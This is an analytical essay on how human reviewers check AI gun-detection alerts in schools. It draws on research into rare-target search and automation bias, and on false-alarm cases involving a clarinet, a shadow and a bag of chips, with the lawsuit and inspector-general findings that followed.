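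Guns are much rarer in a review center than targets in most of these experiments, which typically put a target in 2–5% of the images. Data from the game Airport Scanner come closer to that rarity. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items in luggage, and 30 of them each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found those items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. But the players could do well by concentrating on the common items, whereas a gun-detection analyst has only a few kinds of object to look for.

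A bigger difference between these tasks and the analyst's is that the green box tells the analyst where to look. People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching too soon, and the box removes most of that problem, though it would return if the software boxed an umbrella and there was a gun elsewhere in the frame. The other reason is that people want more evidence before they call something a target, and this could affect an analyst who is looking straight at a pistol. Checking identity cards is a better comparison than searching luggage, because the screener already knows where to look and only has to judge a match. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals also fail to detect rare fake IDs.

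The shift toward answering "absent" was also larger in experiments that told participants after every image whether they were right. Without such feedback, the shift can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe work by Levari and others in which people sorted images one at a time and began to put more things into one category as it became rarer. On that evidence, an analyst who sees no guns for weeks might become more likely to judge a phone to be a gun. But studies of realistic search tasks without feedback have mostly found a weaker shift toward "absent", not a reliable reversal.

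Analysts often hear about their false alarms but rarely about guns they missed. If they confirm a picture, the school or the police will often tell them what the object was, but if they reject one, usually nobody does. This probably makes them more reluctant to confirm, at least until a rejected picture turns out to have shown a gunman.

Airports add fake threats to X-ray images so that targets appear more often and screeners get regular feedback, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. A review center could do the same with old pictures of real guns. However, when Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, the only one that worked, inserting short bursts with many targets and feedback, also increased false alarms.

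Motivation may help as well. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that intrinsic motivation reduces people's tendency to miss rare targets, and ZeroEyes recruits people who care about preventing shootings. Rewards are less promising, because *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two worked against each other.

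### When the software has already drawn a box

The green box may instead push analysts toward accepting the AI's suggestion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one would have judged differently alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI favorably.

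At ZeroEyes, however, rejecting the software's suggestion takes a click, while accepting it leads to several phone calls. Taken on its own, the finding about effort therefore predicts too many rejections. The finding about attitudes predicts too many acceptances if, as seems likely, people who take a job at an AI company tend to think well of its software.

Experts seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who had no stake in the answers and an incentive to hurry. Where experts did a task from their own work, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none. This counts in favor of ZeroEyes, whose analysts review images for a living. But according to the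 survey, harder tasks can increase the bias, and it is hard to judge a blurred object that looks like a gun.

Experiments with breast X-rays are closer in form to the analyst's job, though the participants were amateurs. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) showed 152 people 300 images each, 10% of which contained a cancer, and gave them no feedback. Beside some images, a computer message said that a cancer was present or likely. People reported more nonexistent cancers when they saw that message, even though it was right only 20 times out of 110. Software can influence people even when most of its warnings are wrong, as most of a gun detector's are.

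Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, put a red box on the image itself, a display almost the same as the ZeroEyes screen. They tested 645 people on images, 6% of which contained a cancer. The overall false-alarm rate with boxes was no higher than in a group who saw no boxes, and in one condition it was lower. This is mildly reassuring, but the rate pools images with and without boxes, so people may have made more false alarms on the boxed images, the only kind ZeroEyes analysts see, and fewer on the rest.

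In the same experiment, the researchers told some participants how often the box would find a cancer that was there. Those participants made more false alarms than people who used the same system without being told. The increase appeared when the box found 33% or 67% of the cancers, but not when it found 83%. Perhaps the participants mistook the share of cancers the system finds for the share of its boxes that are right. A gun-detection analyst who is told in training that the software catches 95% of guns could easily make the same mistake, even if only one in 2,000 of its boxes contains a gun.

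A detector that is almost always wrong can also teach people to ignore it. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms make operators slower and less likely to respond. The effect would push analysts toward rejecting alerts, but whether it outweighs their fear of missing a real gun probably depends on the image. When the object looks like an umbrella or a shadow, the rarity of real guns, habit and distrust of the software all favor rejection, which is usually correct. When someone is holding a phone in a two-handed grip, the analyst has real doubt and only a few seconds to decide, and fear of missing a mass shooter probably matters most.

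ZeroEyes could not easily measure the bias from its ordinary records. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a standard method is to count the cases in which someone abandons a correct first judgment for a machine's wrong suggestion. ZeroEyes analysts never make a first judgment without the machine, because the box is there from the start. Showing the box this early may also make the bias worse. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites evidence that people rely too much on a computer's marks particularly when the marks appear with the image, and less when they appear after an initial decision. To measure the bias, ZeroEyes could show analysts enlarged pictures without the box, mixed with pictures the software had not flagged, and record their answers before revealing which ones it had flagged.

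### What a few more seconds would buy

Looking longer at the same still image probably would not help much. In Wolfe's later experiments, forcing people to respond more slowly did not improve detection. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which an enforced delay reduced the shift toward answering "absent", but time limits made no reliable difference in their pooled data.

Having analysts confirm each answer with a second button press might be worth the extra fraction of a second. People who give the same answer hundreds of times in a row sometimes press the usual key before they can stop themselves. Patterson and Kunar made participants confirm every answer so that they could correct such slips. A ZeroEyes analyst usually presses the key that rejects the image, so this slip would mean missing a gun.

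Video would add much more because it contains new information. To use invented figures, suppose a still picture looks very much like a gun, with an L of 200. If p is 0.0005, the chance that it shows a gun is only about 9%. The analyst then watches the next five seconds. If the person's movements are 50 times more probable with a gun than with a phone, the chance rises to about 83%. If they are 50 times more probable with a phone, it falls to about 0.2%. Either result makes the decision much easier, but a person who stands still or walks out of view may reveal nothing.

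The software already works from live video, so the technology doesn't prevent analysts from seeing footage. Omnilert's notifications can include video as well as enlarged images, according to Matthews. ZeroEyes's description of the analyst's screen mentions an image that can be enhanced but doesn't mention a video clip, though analysts may be able to check other camera angles.

Whether five seconds is too long to wait depends on who is responding. The delay adds about 2% to the response time if the police need four minutes to arrive, but it may matter a great deal to a teacher who could lock a classroom door. A vendor could warn the school at once and, if the still image is doubtful, delay calling the police until the analyst has watched the clip. There is no reason to wait if the image clearly shows a rifle.

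### Human review as a reason to permit the software

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) made a broader case against relying on people to catch a machine's mistakes. Many laws and policies let governments use an algorithm as long as a person oversees or has some control over the final decision. Legislators assume that this person will protect the public from the algorithm's errors, but Green objected that nobody had examined this assumption thoroughly. If people cannot provide that protection, he argued, the requirement makes things worse, because it reduces the pressure on governments to justify the algorithm without fixing its faults.

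The argument applies well to gun detection. In its *Trusted by Design* brochure, ZeroEyes says that "AI alone shouldn't make life-critical calls" and presents its analysts as the solution. A school board that hears this may feel less need to ask how often the software or the analysts are wrong.

Defenders of human review can answer that the alternative is worse. In the invented example, even the strict threshold produced 20,000 false detections for 45 guns, which no police force would tolerate. Analysts who reject all but a few dozen are plainly useful, whatever their biases. Defenders can also point to the studies of experts at their own work, since Green's worry is weaker if practiced reviewers mostly resist bad suggestions.

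Both answers are good, but neither fully meets the objection. Under Green's argument, the reviewers can stay, but there must be evidence that they can do what their employer promises. A high rejection rate alone is not enough. The evidence from other experts is encouraging, but most of them were not looking for something that appears once in thousands of pictures.

Reviewers may do better if someone checks their work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts. The Seminole County contract gives the analyst "sole and absolute discretion" and, when the analyst rejects a picture, requires only that the analyst log it.

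## When reviewers confirm something that is not a gun

The Seminole County schools' contract gives analysts that discretion, and on December 9, 2025, analysts made a wrong decision that became public. A boy at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, walked down a hallway holding a clarinet like a rifle. He was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day. The ZeroEyes software flagged him. Reason's *Brickbat* (2025) reported that human reviewers then confirmed the threat and alerted the police, and the school went into a "Code Red" lockdown.

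Officers rushed to the school over a suspected rifle. According to the police report quoted in WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*, the boy held the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle". After a further review of the school's security cameras, dispatchers told the officers that the weapon was likely an instrument. This was correct, and the school lifted the lockdown.

Principal Melissa Laudani wrote to families that an "automated system" had detected a student holding an instrument as if it were a weapon, and she asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school. Her message, which appears in full in WKMG's *Student holding instrument like a gun prompts automated system* (2025), told parents neither that the student was in costume nor that an analyst had approved the alert. The police wrote on Facebook that the children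 "were never in any danger". The clarinet was harmless, but the boy may have been in danger because armed officers were on their way to find him while he was wearing a tactical vest.

### Why a second look caught the mistake

The dispatchers probably had better material to look at, because they worked from the school's cameras, whereas a ZeroEyes analyst starts from a still image. ZeroEyes' *Executive Summary*, a sales document, lists analysts' lack of access to live camera feeds as one of the company's privacy protections. Analysts can sometimes check other camera angles, but this restriction limits what they can find out. A clarinet is about two feet long, shorter than most rifles, but length is hard to judge in one picture of someone standing at an angle. A few seconds of video might have shown the boy turn, lower the instrument or put it to his mouth.

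Expressing doubt was also less risky for the dispatchers than for an analyst. If an analyst doubts a picture and rejects it, nobody goes to the school. The dispatchers could voice their doubts while police were already on the way, so they did not have to choose between risking a massacre or embarrassment.

Someone familiar with the school might also have known about the dress-up day, which made the boy's clothes weaker evidence of a gun. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one raw detection in 2,000 shows a gun, and that an object and posture like the boy's are 50 times more common in detections with a gun than in those without one. The chance of a gun is then about 2%. On an ordinary day, camouflage and a tactical vest might be 100 times more common among people carrying rifles than among students carrying clarinets, which would raise the chance to 71%. On a day when many students come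 in costume, the same clothes might be only three times more common, which would raise it to 7%. ZeroEyes' customers can already warn the center about drills, and a school could warn it about costumes in the same way.

It is not publicly known whether the vest influenced the analyst. ZeroEyes promises "no bias based on clothing", which may well be true of software that looks only for guns, but the analyst sees the whole person. In Matter News' *AI weapon-detection systems make their way to central Ohio schools*, Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, a technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, argued that when a reviewer has only seconds, first impressions will affect what the reviewer sees, so false positives will not fall equally on all groups. She had no error rates by race or dress to support this, and neither does anyone else outside the companies.

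Second looks can also be wrong. A dispatcher can mistake a real rifle for an instrument, and that error could kill someone. In the earlier invented example, customers received 49 real alerts and 50 false ones. If a second look withdrew 80% of the false alerts and 2% of the real ones, 48 real and 10 false alerts would remain, and precision would rise from about 50% to 83%. That is a large gain for very little delay, because the second look can take place while the police are driving, but one real gun would be wrongly called harmless. The benefit also depends on the correction reaching the officers in time. It did at Lawton Chiles, but two months earlier at Kenwood High School in Maryland, officers confronted teenagers over a bag of chips after the alert had been canceled, according to the lawsuit that Matthews described.

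### A shadow at Brazoswood High School

In October 2023, ZeroEyes analysts confirmed a rifle at Brazoswood High School in Clute, Texas. Unlike at Lawton Chiles, where the boy was holding an object as if it were a gun, there was no such object at Brazoswood.

The Brazosport school district had installed the system that February. At the time, Law Officer ran an endorsement that called verification by military and police veterans "crucial". On a Wednesday morning, as parents were dropping off their children, the software flagged a student outside the school. Dustin Brooks, ZeroEyes' chief customer officer, said afterwards that the background contained brush, shadow and a ditch, and that the student's arm was positioned as if holding an assault rifle. In *Students vote to end AI surveillance contract* (2026), David Riedman, a school shooting researcher and critic of the company, described the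 same image as a shadow on a drainage ditch that lined up with a person walking past.

ZeroEyes staff passed the image to school officials, who decided to lock down, according to KPRC 2's *Brazoswood High School false active shooter lockdown prompts concerns*. Brooks said his analysts "erred on the side of safety" and told the school they believed the object was a rifle. The district notified parents at about 7:40 a.m., after one father had already received a text from his daughter, who was hiding.

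A later frame would probably have shown that the student was not carrying a rifle, because a rifle would have moved with him as he walked, while the ditch would have stayed in place. The ZeroEyes software was reading ten frames a second as early as 2020, so later frames very likely existed, although the analyst may not have had them. This error would have been much easier to fix than the clarinet error, because another second or two of video could have separated the shadow from the arm.

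Riedman argues that people whose job is to look for guns are primed to see ambiguous objects as guns. The experiments on rare targets mostly suggest the opposite. The district also said that in the months before the lockdown, ZeroEyes staff had dismissed other photos of potential weapons before anyone at the district received an alert, which counts against a general readiness to see guns. Still, these analysts thought they saw a rifle in a ditch, and fear of missing a gunman could explain that error even if they rejected nearly everything else.

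### Props, toys and a mock musket

Replicas are harder to classify, because the reviewer may have seen the object correctly and still brought the police for nothing. In June 2024, a camera system at St. John Fisher University near Rochester, New York, detected two theater rehearsal props in an auditorium as guns. The university sent an emergency alert at 5:54 p.m., sheriff's deputies searched the auditorium, and the lockdown ended at about 6:09, according to Campus Safety's *St. John Fisher* (2024). Neither that account nor WHEC's *Gun scare at St. John Fisher turns out to be false alarm* names the vendor or mentions a human reviewer, so the case is not evidence that a review center failed. It does show why a reviewer could have trouble with replicas, since a good prop is meant to look like a gun from the back row of a theater and a security camera often has a worse view than that.

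Video does not solve this problem. VOLT's reviewers watch a clip with a few seconds before and after the flagged moment, according to Igbonoba, yet VOLT's customer in Robinson, Texas, received the toy gun and color guard alerts. A reviewer can see from a clip that a supposed rifle is a shadow or a supposed pistol is a phone, but the clip shows much less about whether a gun-shaped object can fire. To judge that, the reviewer needs to recognize the setting, such as a halftime show, or ask someone who is there.

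Cliff Everton, head of public safety at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, told students in March 2026 that ZeroEyes had sent five notifications since January, each for something like a mock musket or a Nerf gun. The Flat Hat's *Associate Vice President for Public Safety Cliff Everton addresses Senate* called these false positives, while Everton called them "non-lethal" notifications. A month later, he said the system had still detected only water guns, Nerf blasters and similar items, according to The Flat Hat's *Student Assembly hosts Division of Public Safety for conversation on Flock surveillance*.

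Everton's word matches a category that ZeroEyes already uses. In its executive summary, the company says it reports toys and BB guns "through separate channels" so that people can respond calmly. If ZeroEyes marked the William & Mary images that way before sending them, the analysts did well, because they recognized five toys, told the police department what they were, and let it decide whether to send anyone. A strict count of false alarms would still treat all five as failures.

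### Whether the clarinet alert was an error

Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, said that the clarinet alert was not an error. The company explained that customers want an alert if there is even a "fraction of a doubt" that the threat might be real. Chad Marlow, a senior policy counsel at the American Civil Liberties Union, in effect blamed the pressure on reviewers, arguing that a reviewer who has been told that seconds matter will lean toward seeing a gun.

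Alaimo is right that a false alert can come from a sensible decision, but what people are told is still wrong. If a picture shows someone in a tactical vest with a long dark object at the shoulder, calling the police may be the best choice with the information available, given how much worse it is to miss an attacker. Similarly, a doctor who orders a biopsy of a lump that proves benign has not made a mistake, but would not tell the patient beforehand that it was cancer.

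His account of what customers want fits some of them. WKMG reported that Kylee Ciullo, a parent at Lawton Chiles, shared a reply in which the Seminole superintendent said the safety system had worked as intended. Brazosport was less satisfied. It thanked its police and defended the lockdown as a precaution, but it also called the event a false alarm and began discussing that and the disruption with ZeroEyes. In Ohio, the superintendent of Dublin City Schools turned the product down in April 2025 because he was "not comfortable with the product's reliability", according to emails obtained by Matter News. He did not say whether he was worried about false alarms or missed guns.

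The customer and the person on camera are also different people. In the William & Mary referendum, 89.6% of voters wanted to end the contract, and one reason in the ballot explanation was that ZeroEyes had released no accuracy data, according to Riedman. Everton had said beforehand that the result would not affect the college's decision. A school board or a police chief may want every doubtful image, but students have to hide in a classroom or face the officers.

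Marlow's claim is harder to test because it could mean two things. Reviewers under pressure might mistake a clarinet for a rifle, or they might see that the picture is doubtful and send it anyway. Brooks's remark about erring on the side of safety and the "fraction of a doubt" standard, which requires reviewers to send doubtful pictures, both suggest the second. In that case the tendency to confirm guns is company policy, and better eyesight or more training would not remove it. ZeroEyes adds to the pressure by advertising its speed. Its executive summary gives three to five seconds as the average time to verify a detection and alert people, while most of its material says "as fast as".

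If reviewers did label the William & Mary toys correctly, that is evidence against the stronger version of Marlow's claim, since they were working at the same speed and still recognized that gun-shaped objects were not guns. But a bright plastic Nerf blaster is easy to recognize. Speed probably matters much more for a clarinet held at the shoulder, and neither side has published how long the analyst spent on that case.

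TechSpot concluded that human review "apparently failed" at Lawton Chiles. By Alaimo's standard it worked, because customers had asked for doubtful images and were sent one. By that standard, the fault was in how the product had been described to customers.

### The promise that every alert is real

In its public FAQ, ZeroEyes tells customers they can trust that an alert "is a real threat that requires a response". One version of its operations-center page says that human verification "ensures zero false positives", while another says only that it "minimizes false positives". Only the claim of minimizing false positives is compatible with sending images when there is a fraction of a doubt.

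Sending alerts for doubtful pictures catches more guns but makes a larger share of the alerts false. If analysts judge probabilities well, the share of alerts that show a real gun will be close to the average probability they gave the pictures they sent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one month they see 100 clear pictures, with an average 97% chance of showing a gun, and 200 doubtful ones, with an average chance of 10%. If they send only the clear ones, 97% of the alerts are real. If they send everything, they find 20 more guns, but only 117 of the 300 alerts, or 39%, are real.

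Either policy may be reasonable. Twenty guns are a lot to miss, and a school could decide that catching them is worth 180 false alarms. But a vendor that follows the second policy cannot promise what the first delivers. More skilled analysts would not fix this, because even if they correctly estimate that a picture has a 10% chance of showing a gun, nine out of ten such pictures will be harmless.

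Alaimo told Matter News that most ZeroEyes customers have never received a false positive. That may be true, but it could be true even with hundreds of false alarms. If 500 fell at random on 1,000 customers, about 600 would get none. The company could also truthfully say William & Mary had no false positives if it counts Nerf guns as correct non-lethal notifications. The clarinet might not count as a false positive either if it was "no error".

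### Confirmed alerts that found real guns

Reviewers also confirm real guns, and those cases should be considered alongside the clarinet. The news site StateScoop reported one at a Texas elementary school. Matter News quoted Alaimo as saying that the software had detected "thousands of real brandished firearms" in and around schools and other facilities. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026), a trade article, contrasts a district whose system had identified six real firearms with another whose system had mistaken a bag of chips for a weapon. The districts used different systems, so these results can't be used to calculate a ratio of successes to mistakes.

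Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who has written about the limits of these systems, told Matter News that police who reach a school shooting even 60 seconds earlier could save many people. He also doubted that anyone will be able to show how many lives the technology saves, since prevented attacks are hard to measure.

The outcomes that ZeroEyes publishes do not show how often its alerts were correct. From January through October 2026, the company counted more than 160 "apprehensions" after its alerts, or about one for every 29 customer notifications. It defines an apprehension as a case where police or security guards found the person in the alert and physically stopped or detained them. The person need not have had a gun or been arrested or charged, so handcuffing a student over a bag of chips would count. The total also leaves out real guns that led to no detention,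 such as a police officer's own rifle. The company states on the same page that it does not claim these outcomes prevented a shooting.

When Matter News asked how many prosecutions had followed from ZeroEyes alerts, Alaimo said the company does not monitor the legal outcome of most incidents. That is reasonable for a security company, which has no power over prosecutors, but it means outsiders have to rely on individual stories.

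Those stories support the use of cameras and reviewers better than they support the "fraction of a doubt" rule. If a picture plainly shows a man with a rifle, analysts would confirm it under either a strict or a loose standard. The loose standard helps only when the gun is real but a careful reviewer would have found the picture doubtful. ZeroEyes may have many such cases, and they would be its best answer to Marlow. A useful account of a successful alert would therefore include how sure the analyst was before anyone found the gun.

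### How "verified" hides the analyst's doubt

At Brazoswood, the analysts were apparently unsure whether the object was a rifle and sent the alert to err on the side of safety. But the school heard only that they believed it was a rifle.

An analyst's doubt can be lost before an alert reaches officers, even if nobody lies. On the analyst's screen, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a gun presses the same button as someone who is certain. A police dispatcher then has to turn the alert into a few words for officers who are driving, and "a student with a rifle" is shorter and more useful to them than an account of what the picture might show.

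Confirmation adds accuracy on average, so police are right to take a confirmed alert far more seriously than a raw detection, but they may trust it too much. Someone who learns that analysts reject 99.95% of harmless pictures could easily conclude that a confirmed alert is 99.95% certain, when only about half of the confirmed alerts in the earlier example were real. A dispatcher who hears that software detected a gun and a veteran verified it cannot know how rare guns were among the pictures the veteran saw.

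The gap is wider for a doubtful picture. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that it shows a gun and sends it under the loose policy. Because the message is identical to the one sent for an obvious rifle, the approval makes the recipient much more confident that there is a gun, even though the chance is still only 10% by the analyst's own estimate.

ZeroEyes sells this confidence openly. In a brochure with a file date of December 3, 2025, six days before the clarinet alert, it told security managers that their problem was "a lack of credibility", not a lack of technology, and that nobody trusts a machine to make the final call when the stakes are high. Alarms do need to be credible, because they protect nobody if everyone ignores them, and the customer quoted by Security Informed had seen a neighboring district's staff ignore theirs. But people will believe a former soldier's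 confirmation even if it is unreliable, so a buyer who asks only whether staff respond to the alerts will not learn whether the confirmations are reliable.

People can still cite a reviewer's approval as evidence of danger after the mistake is known. After the object was known to be a clarinet, WKMG quoted Ciullo defending the system by saying events were "serious enough that a professional thought the school should go into lockdown". She fairly complained that accounts of the incident left out the costume, which made the alert look sillier than it was. But she treated the professional's approval as evidence that the danger had been serious, when the question was whether the professional should have approved the alert.

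### An alert that admits doubt

Analysts could instead include their doubts in the message. In the clarinet case, it might have read: "Person in hallway holding a long object at the shoulder. Possibly a rifle. Judged from one still image; checking further." An officer could read this in a few seconds and learn both what the analyst saw and what they concluded.

The companies already have most of what they need to tell customers that a reviewer has looked at an alert and still isn't sure. IntelliSee sends its customers an "unclear" label. ZeroEyes has a separate channel for toys, but it is for objects that the analyst has recognized as harmless. Omnilert's notifications include the alert's status, according to Matthews, but that may show only whether someone has reviewed the alert.

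Campus-wide emergency messages also don't indicate how certain a threat is. After the prop-gun lockdown, St. John Fisher's president said the university's alerts must now use the terms "urgent", "emergency" or "critical". An emergency alert can be an ordinary weather closure, while a critical one means an immediate threat or a lockdown, according to Campus Safety. The terms are based on how serious the event would be, so a possible gunman and a confirmed one would both be "critical".

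An officer who expects a confirmed gunman may interpret a sudden movement differently from one who knows the object could be an instrument. The extra words could therefore matter even if, as a vendor might object, police will treat a possible rifle as a rifle. Police would certainly still come, and they should. Nobody appears to have tested whether the wording of gun-detection alerts affects how officers respond, but a police department could do so fairly cheaply in training by giving officers the same scene with differently worded messages.

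Schools may also learn to ignore the doubtful alerts. In the example with 300 alerts, nine out of ten doubtful ones are harmless, so a tired principal may stop looking after the fifth and could miss the 20 real guns among them. Mixing the doubtful alerts with the clear ones would spread the distrust to all 300, including the 97 clear pictures of real guns. The father at Brazoswood made this point when he told KPRC 2 that repeated false alarms were "kind of like the boy who cried wolf".

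Analysts who fear blame might also overuse the middle category, since someone who calls every picture "unclear" can never be badly wrong. A vendor would have to track how often each analyst used the label and how often those pictures turned out to show guns. The vendor might also worry about lawsuits if it labeled a real attacker "unclear", though it already faces the same risk whenever an analyst rejects a doubtful picture.

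At Brazoswood, the school would probably have locked down even if the reviewers had said they were unsure. Even a one-in-ten chance of a rifle outside a school at drop-off time is a good reason to bring the children in and lock the doors. But someone at the school could have checked the camera while others locked the doors, and the officers would have known that they might find only a student walking past a ditch.

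## When a canceled alert still brings armed police

On the evening of October 20, 2025, safety staff in Baltimore County, Maryland, looked at a picture of a supposed gunman at Kenwood High School, saw no gun, and canceled the alert within two minutes. Armed police still arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation and handcuffed students who had been eating chips. Unlike the analysts at Lawton Chiles and Brazoswood, who misjudged a picture, the district's reviewers were correct, but the people who acted on the alert did not know the reviewers had found no gun.

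### From the alert to the handcuffs

Taki Allen, who was 16, was sitting outside the school with friends after football practice when Omnilert's software flagged him. Baltimore County Public Schools and the county police published this timeline eight days later:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's school safety director, a safety manager and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
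| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that he had already put the empty Doritos bag in his pocket when officers arrived, aimed their guns at him and ordered him to the ground. They handcuffed him, searched him and found only the bag.

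The police said their officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had at the time. That may be fair to the individual officers, but their department had the correct information 11 minutes before the precinct got the call. Someone from the department had helped cancel the alert, and ten of the 15 people who received it worked for the police.

### Two reviews of one image

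Omnilert's staff had confirmed the image before the district saw it. Blake Mitchell, a company spokesperson, told the Banner that the monitoring team reviewed what appeared to be a firearm, and that the image "was verified and forwarded" to the district's safety team within seconds. Omnilert also sent a short video and the camera's location. The district then reviewed the same image and correctly disagreed with Omnilert's staff.

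They may have been answering different questions. Mitchell said Omnilert forwarded the image for the district's "assessment and decision-making", which sounds like a request for a second opinion. A loose standard is reasonable when someone else will check the work, but "verified" sounds like confirmation that there was a gun.

Mitchell blamed the lighting, the color of the bag and the way Allen was holding it, and maintained that the object still looked like a gun to most people who knew it wasn't one. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert's privacy policy kept the company from releasing the image, so outsiders cannot judge for themselves. The quick cancellation supports Allen's view, but the principal also watched the video and enlarged the image, and she still reported it. She may have thought she saw a gun, or been unsure and called as a precaution.

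Omnilert said the incident was resolved "within moments". The alert was resolved that quickly in Omnilert's system, but the police set out afterward.

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after people complained that the system was ineffective and targeted students of color. The office is an independent state agency that can subpoena witnesses but cannot make arrests, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The office sent its Kenwood findings to the superintendent that November, and The Baltimore Banner reported them.

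The principal had received the alert as a text message, followed its link to the video, and paused the video to enlarge the picture. Investigators concluded that someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told them that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff, and spoken with police, who told her that officers had cleared the school grounds.

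This explanation works best if she had the picture open at about 7:06, when the second text came in. She would then have had about 11 minutes before she contacted the resource officer, and may have spent part of that time trying to reach the safety staff. The students who later sued say she first opened the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation. In that case, both texts were already on her phone, and zooming in explains much less. The page behind the link would also have failed to make the cancellation obvious to someone opening it late.

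The district said it had trained administrators in person before it switched the system on. Investigators could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. They found that it had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. The district's spokesperson told the Banner that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer. Later the same week, the spokesperson corrected this, saying that administrators were expected to work directly with central safety staff. The principal's mistake at 7:17 p.m. on a Monday is easier to understand if the spokesperson still did not know the rule several days into a public controversy.

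The inspector general said the software had responded to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip that stuck out slightly past his fingers. It had not flagged a chip bag as such. Training the software on pictures of chip bags would therefore do little to prevent another false alarm if a phone or a wallet held the same way could also set it off.

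The inspector general also found that the system "did not show any bias", because the software looks at objects and does not consider race or gender. That doesn't rule out bias, since the software could still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if it has more trouble separating a dark object from a dark-skinned hand in poor light. Checking for this would require comparing error rates across groups. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have alerted anyone if Allen and his teammates had been white, which no finding about the software could answer.

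The office made three main recommendations:

- The district's safety office should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should use the Omnilert app and stop relying on text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.
- Executive staff and county police should train on the alert protocols twice a year.

The district said the findings affirmed its internal review and that it would adopt the recommendations. It had already retrained administrators and its police partners in November and reminded resource officers of the after-hours procedures. These steps probably help, but they rely on people remembering a rule during what they think is an emergency. Retraining also addresses only some of what Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, described to The Baltimore Banner as the "multiple failure points" in very bad events.

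### The students' lawsuit

On November 17, 2026, Allen and three of his friends sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The students say that at least six police cruisers pulled up and eight officers ran toward them, several with guns drawn, according to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). They allege that officers forced all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer allegedly thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

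The students also allege that the principal took a screenshot of the original alert and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. Their lawyers say in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. This was probably the software's confidence score, which may not match how often the software is right. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district called for notifying police, so a principal who read the score as a 90% chance of a gunman would have been badly misled.

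The lawyers make a stronger claim against the district in their complaint than in their press release. In the complaint, they say that school officials deployed the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", as quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026). In the press release, they say only that the protocols were not sufficient. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, since the district did have a protocol and it produced the right decision in two minutes.

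Omnilert said it was studying the complaint and was "truly sorry" the students and their families had been frightened. A county spokesperson said the district could not comment on pending litigation. Both statements appear in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarizes other outlets' reporting.

The suit may show whether a vendor can be liable for a false alarm that its customer caught, a question Eberhart (2026) raises in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*. Omnilert could argue that the district canceled the alert and that any harm came from what school and police officials did afterwards. The students could answer that Omnilert's staff approved the picture and that the company designed messages in which a cancellation was easy to miss. The inspector general cleared the software of bias, but the finding about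 zooming in on a phone supports the students' argument about the messages.

The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert's product, or a comparable one, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Adequate procedures are hard to define because most of the obvious safeguards would also slow the response to a real gunman.

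### Whether to alert everyone at once

Baltimore County sent the Kenwood alert to 15 people at once, which allows a faster response. The safety staff took one to two minutes to decide, and if the gun had been real, a principal who had already seen the alert could have used that time to lock the doors.

The disadvantage is that anyone on the list can act on an alert that someone else has canceled. Suppose, in round numbers, that the district has canceled 3,000 alerts since 2023, and that each went to 12 people besides the three who made the decision. That gives 36,000 chances for somebody to miss a cancellation and call the police. If Kenwood was the only time this happened, the recipients have been very careful, and asking them to be even more careful will not achieve much. Cutting the 12 extra recipients to two would leave 6,000 chances. For the same benefit, training would have to make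 each recipient one-sixth as likely to miss a cancellation and call the police.

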